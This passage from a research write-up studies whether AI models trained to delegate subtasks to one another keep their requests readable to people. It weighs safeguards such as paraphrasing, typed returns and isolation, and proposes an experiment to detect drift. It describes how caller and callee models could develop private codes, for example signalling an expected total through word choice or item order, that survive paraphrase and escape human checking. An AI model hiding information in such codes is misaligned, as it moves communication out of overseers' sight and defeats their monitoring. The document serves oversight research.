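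A translator could help with delegation if the callee receives only the translated request. If the callee reads the original while a person reads the translation, the person may approve text that the callee never acted on. Returns are also difficult because both games need an answer key, and the subtasks a caller invents rarely have one. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that training on varied problems with known answers would carry over to problems without them, but they didn't test this.

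### What other safeguards protect and cost

Developers can also change what passes between caller and callee. Some trained systems already include such changes, though usually to improve performance or save computation.

| Measure | What it protects | What it costs | Use in trained delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with varied callees | Plain meaning, against codes that one model knows | More models to run, and requests that suit the weakest | Proposal; E³-Orch only tested with new callees |
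| Paraphrasing each request | Plain meaning, against codes in the exact wording | An extra model call, and possible errors in names and numbers | Proposal |
| Typed returns | Local checking | Less room for unexpected findings | RAO's callees can return lists and other data types |
| Passing only the request | Isolation, and requests that are complete | Repeated background, and lost context | Adaptive Parallel Reasoning and AsyncThink |

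Varying the callees discourages some conventions, as unfamiliar partners do in Hanabi, because the caller gets little reward from a convention that works with only some of them. A convention that works with all the callees would survive, as the "any colour" hint did.

Paraphrasing is closer to Other-Play's relabelling. A fixed outside model rewrites each request in new words before the callee sees it, so a code that depends on writing "incidents" for "spells" stops working reliably. A code can still survive if it depends on the request's content instead of its wording. For example, if the caller signals the total it expects through the order in which it lists the characters, a faithful paraphrase will probably keep that order.

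A typed return has a form that software can check, such as a list of spells with a line number for each. The line numbers let a person find each listed spell in seconds, but finding any spells the list missed still requires reading the whole text. With a strict type, the callee also can't report that the request was mistaken unless the designer adds a field for comments.

E³-Orch took a related approach on the caller's side, giving a small reward for plans that have all the required fields and can run. With this reward, 95.4% of plans could run, compared with 60.4% without it. The text of each subtask is only one field in the plan, and the reward doesn't depend on whether a person could understand that text.

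*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) combines typed returns with isolation in the software around the model. Each callee gets its assigned item, the relevant excerpts and instructions on output format, and callees of the same caller share no memory. Unlike rewards, these rules hold whatever a model learns. But they don't control what the caller writes in the request, so developers would still need something like an out-of-scope judge, criteria fixed in advance or one of the remedies for language drift.

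### An experiment before and after training

One experiment could test all four conditions on a model trained with RAO, the method in which Gandhi and colleagues reward every callee for its own subtask. The researchers would save the model before training, at several points during it and at the end, and repeat the training at least three times. They would use both halves of *Oolong*: the role-playing transcripts, where requests are free text, and the synthetic lists, where software can look up the correct label of every item.

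| Condition | Test | Result that favours readability | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning | People and an outside model carry out requests from the caller and matched requests from a person | They agree with the trained callee about equally often on both kinds | Agreement falls during training, but only on the caller's requests |
| Isolation | Researchers plant a false total in the caller's context | Callees' counts don't change | Counts shift towards the false total although no request mentions it |
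| Local checking | People judge returns, half of which contain a planted error, within a time limit | They find as many errors as before training | They find fewer |
| Composition | Researchers replace every return with a correct one and let the caller finish | The final answer is nearly always right | The answer is often wrong despite correct returns |

If the planted total shifts the counts, rerunning the logged requests with fresh copies would show whether the total reached the callees through a side channel. If the shift remains, the caller has put information about the total into the wording of its requests, which is a failure of plain meaning.

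The composition test would miss a caller's misunderstanding of the original question if it rarely changes the answer. People should therefore also see the original question with the list of requests and say, before seeing any returns, whether correct answers to the requests would be enough to answer the original question.

As an easy first test that needs no human readers, the researchers pair the caller from one training run with the callees from another. If the success rate drops, the copies in each run have probably developed their own conventions. If it doesn't, the runs may still have developed the same conventions, because they all start from the same model.

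The human part is feasible. With 200 requests from before training and 200 from after, each from a different tree, the researchers would detect a fall in agreement from 90% to 80% about four times in five. Detecting smaller changes would take more requests. At 20 minutes per chunk, carrying out these 400 requests and 400 matched ones would take about 270 hours. For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments of up to 45 seconds each, which is at most 200 hours.

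If the outside model agrees with the callee and people don't, that would suggest the models interpret the requests in a way that people don't, and training with more varied models wouldn't fix it. If people do equally badly with requests written before and after training, that would point to a problem in the starting model or its prompt. If agreement is high after 100 training steps and lower after 1,000, short experiments like most of those published so far would have missed the change.

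The researchers should also train a second version that gives every callee the root's reward, as Gandhi and colleagues did in one of their comparisons. This would show whether RAO's outside judge helps keep the wording of requests ordinary. If requests stay readable only with the judge, developers would have a reason to keep it even where the shared reward performs as well.
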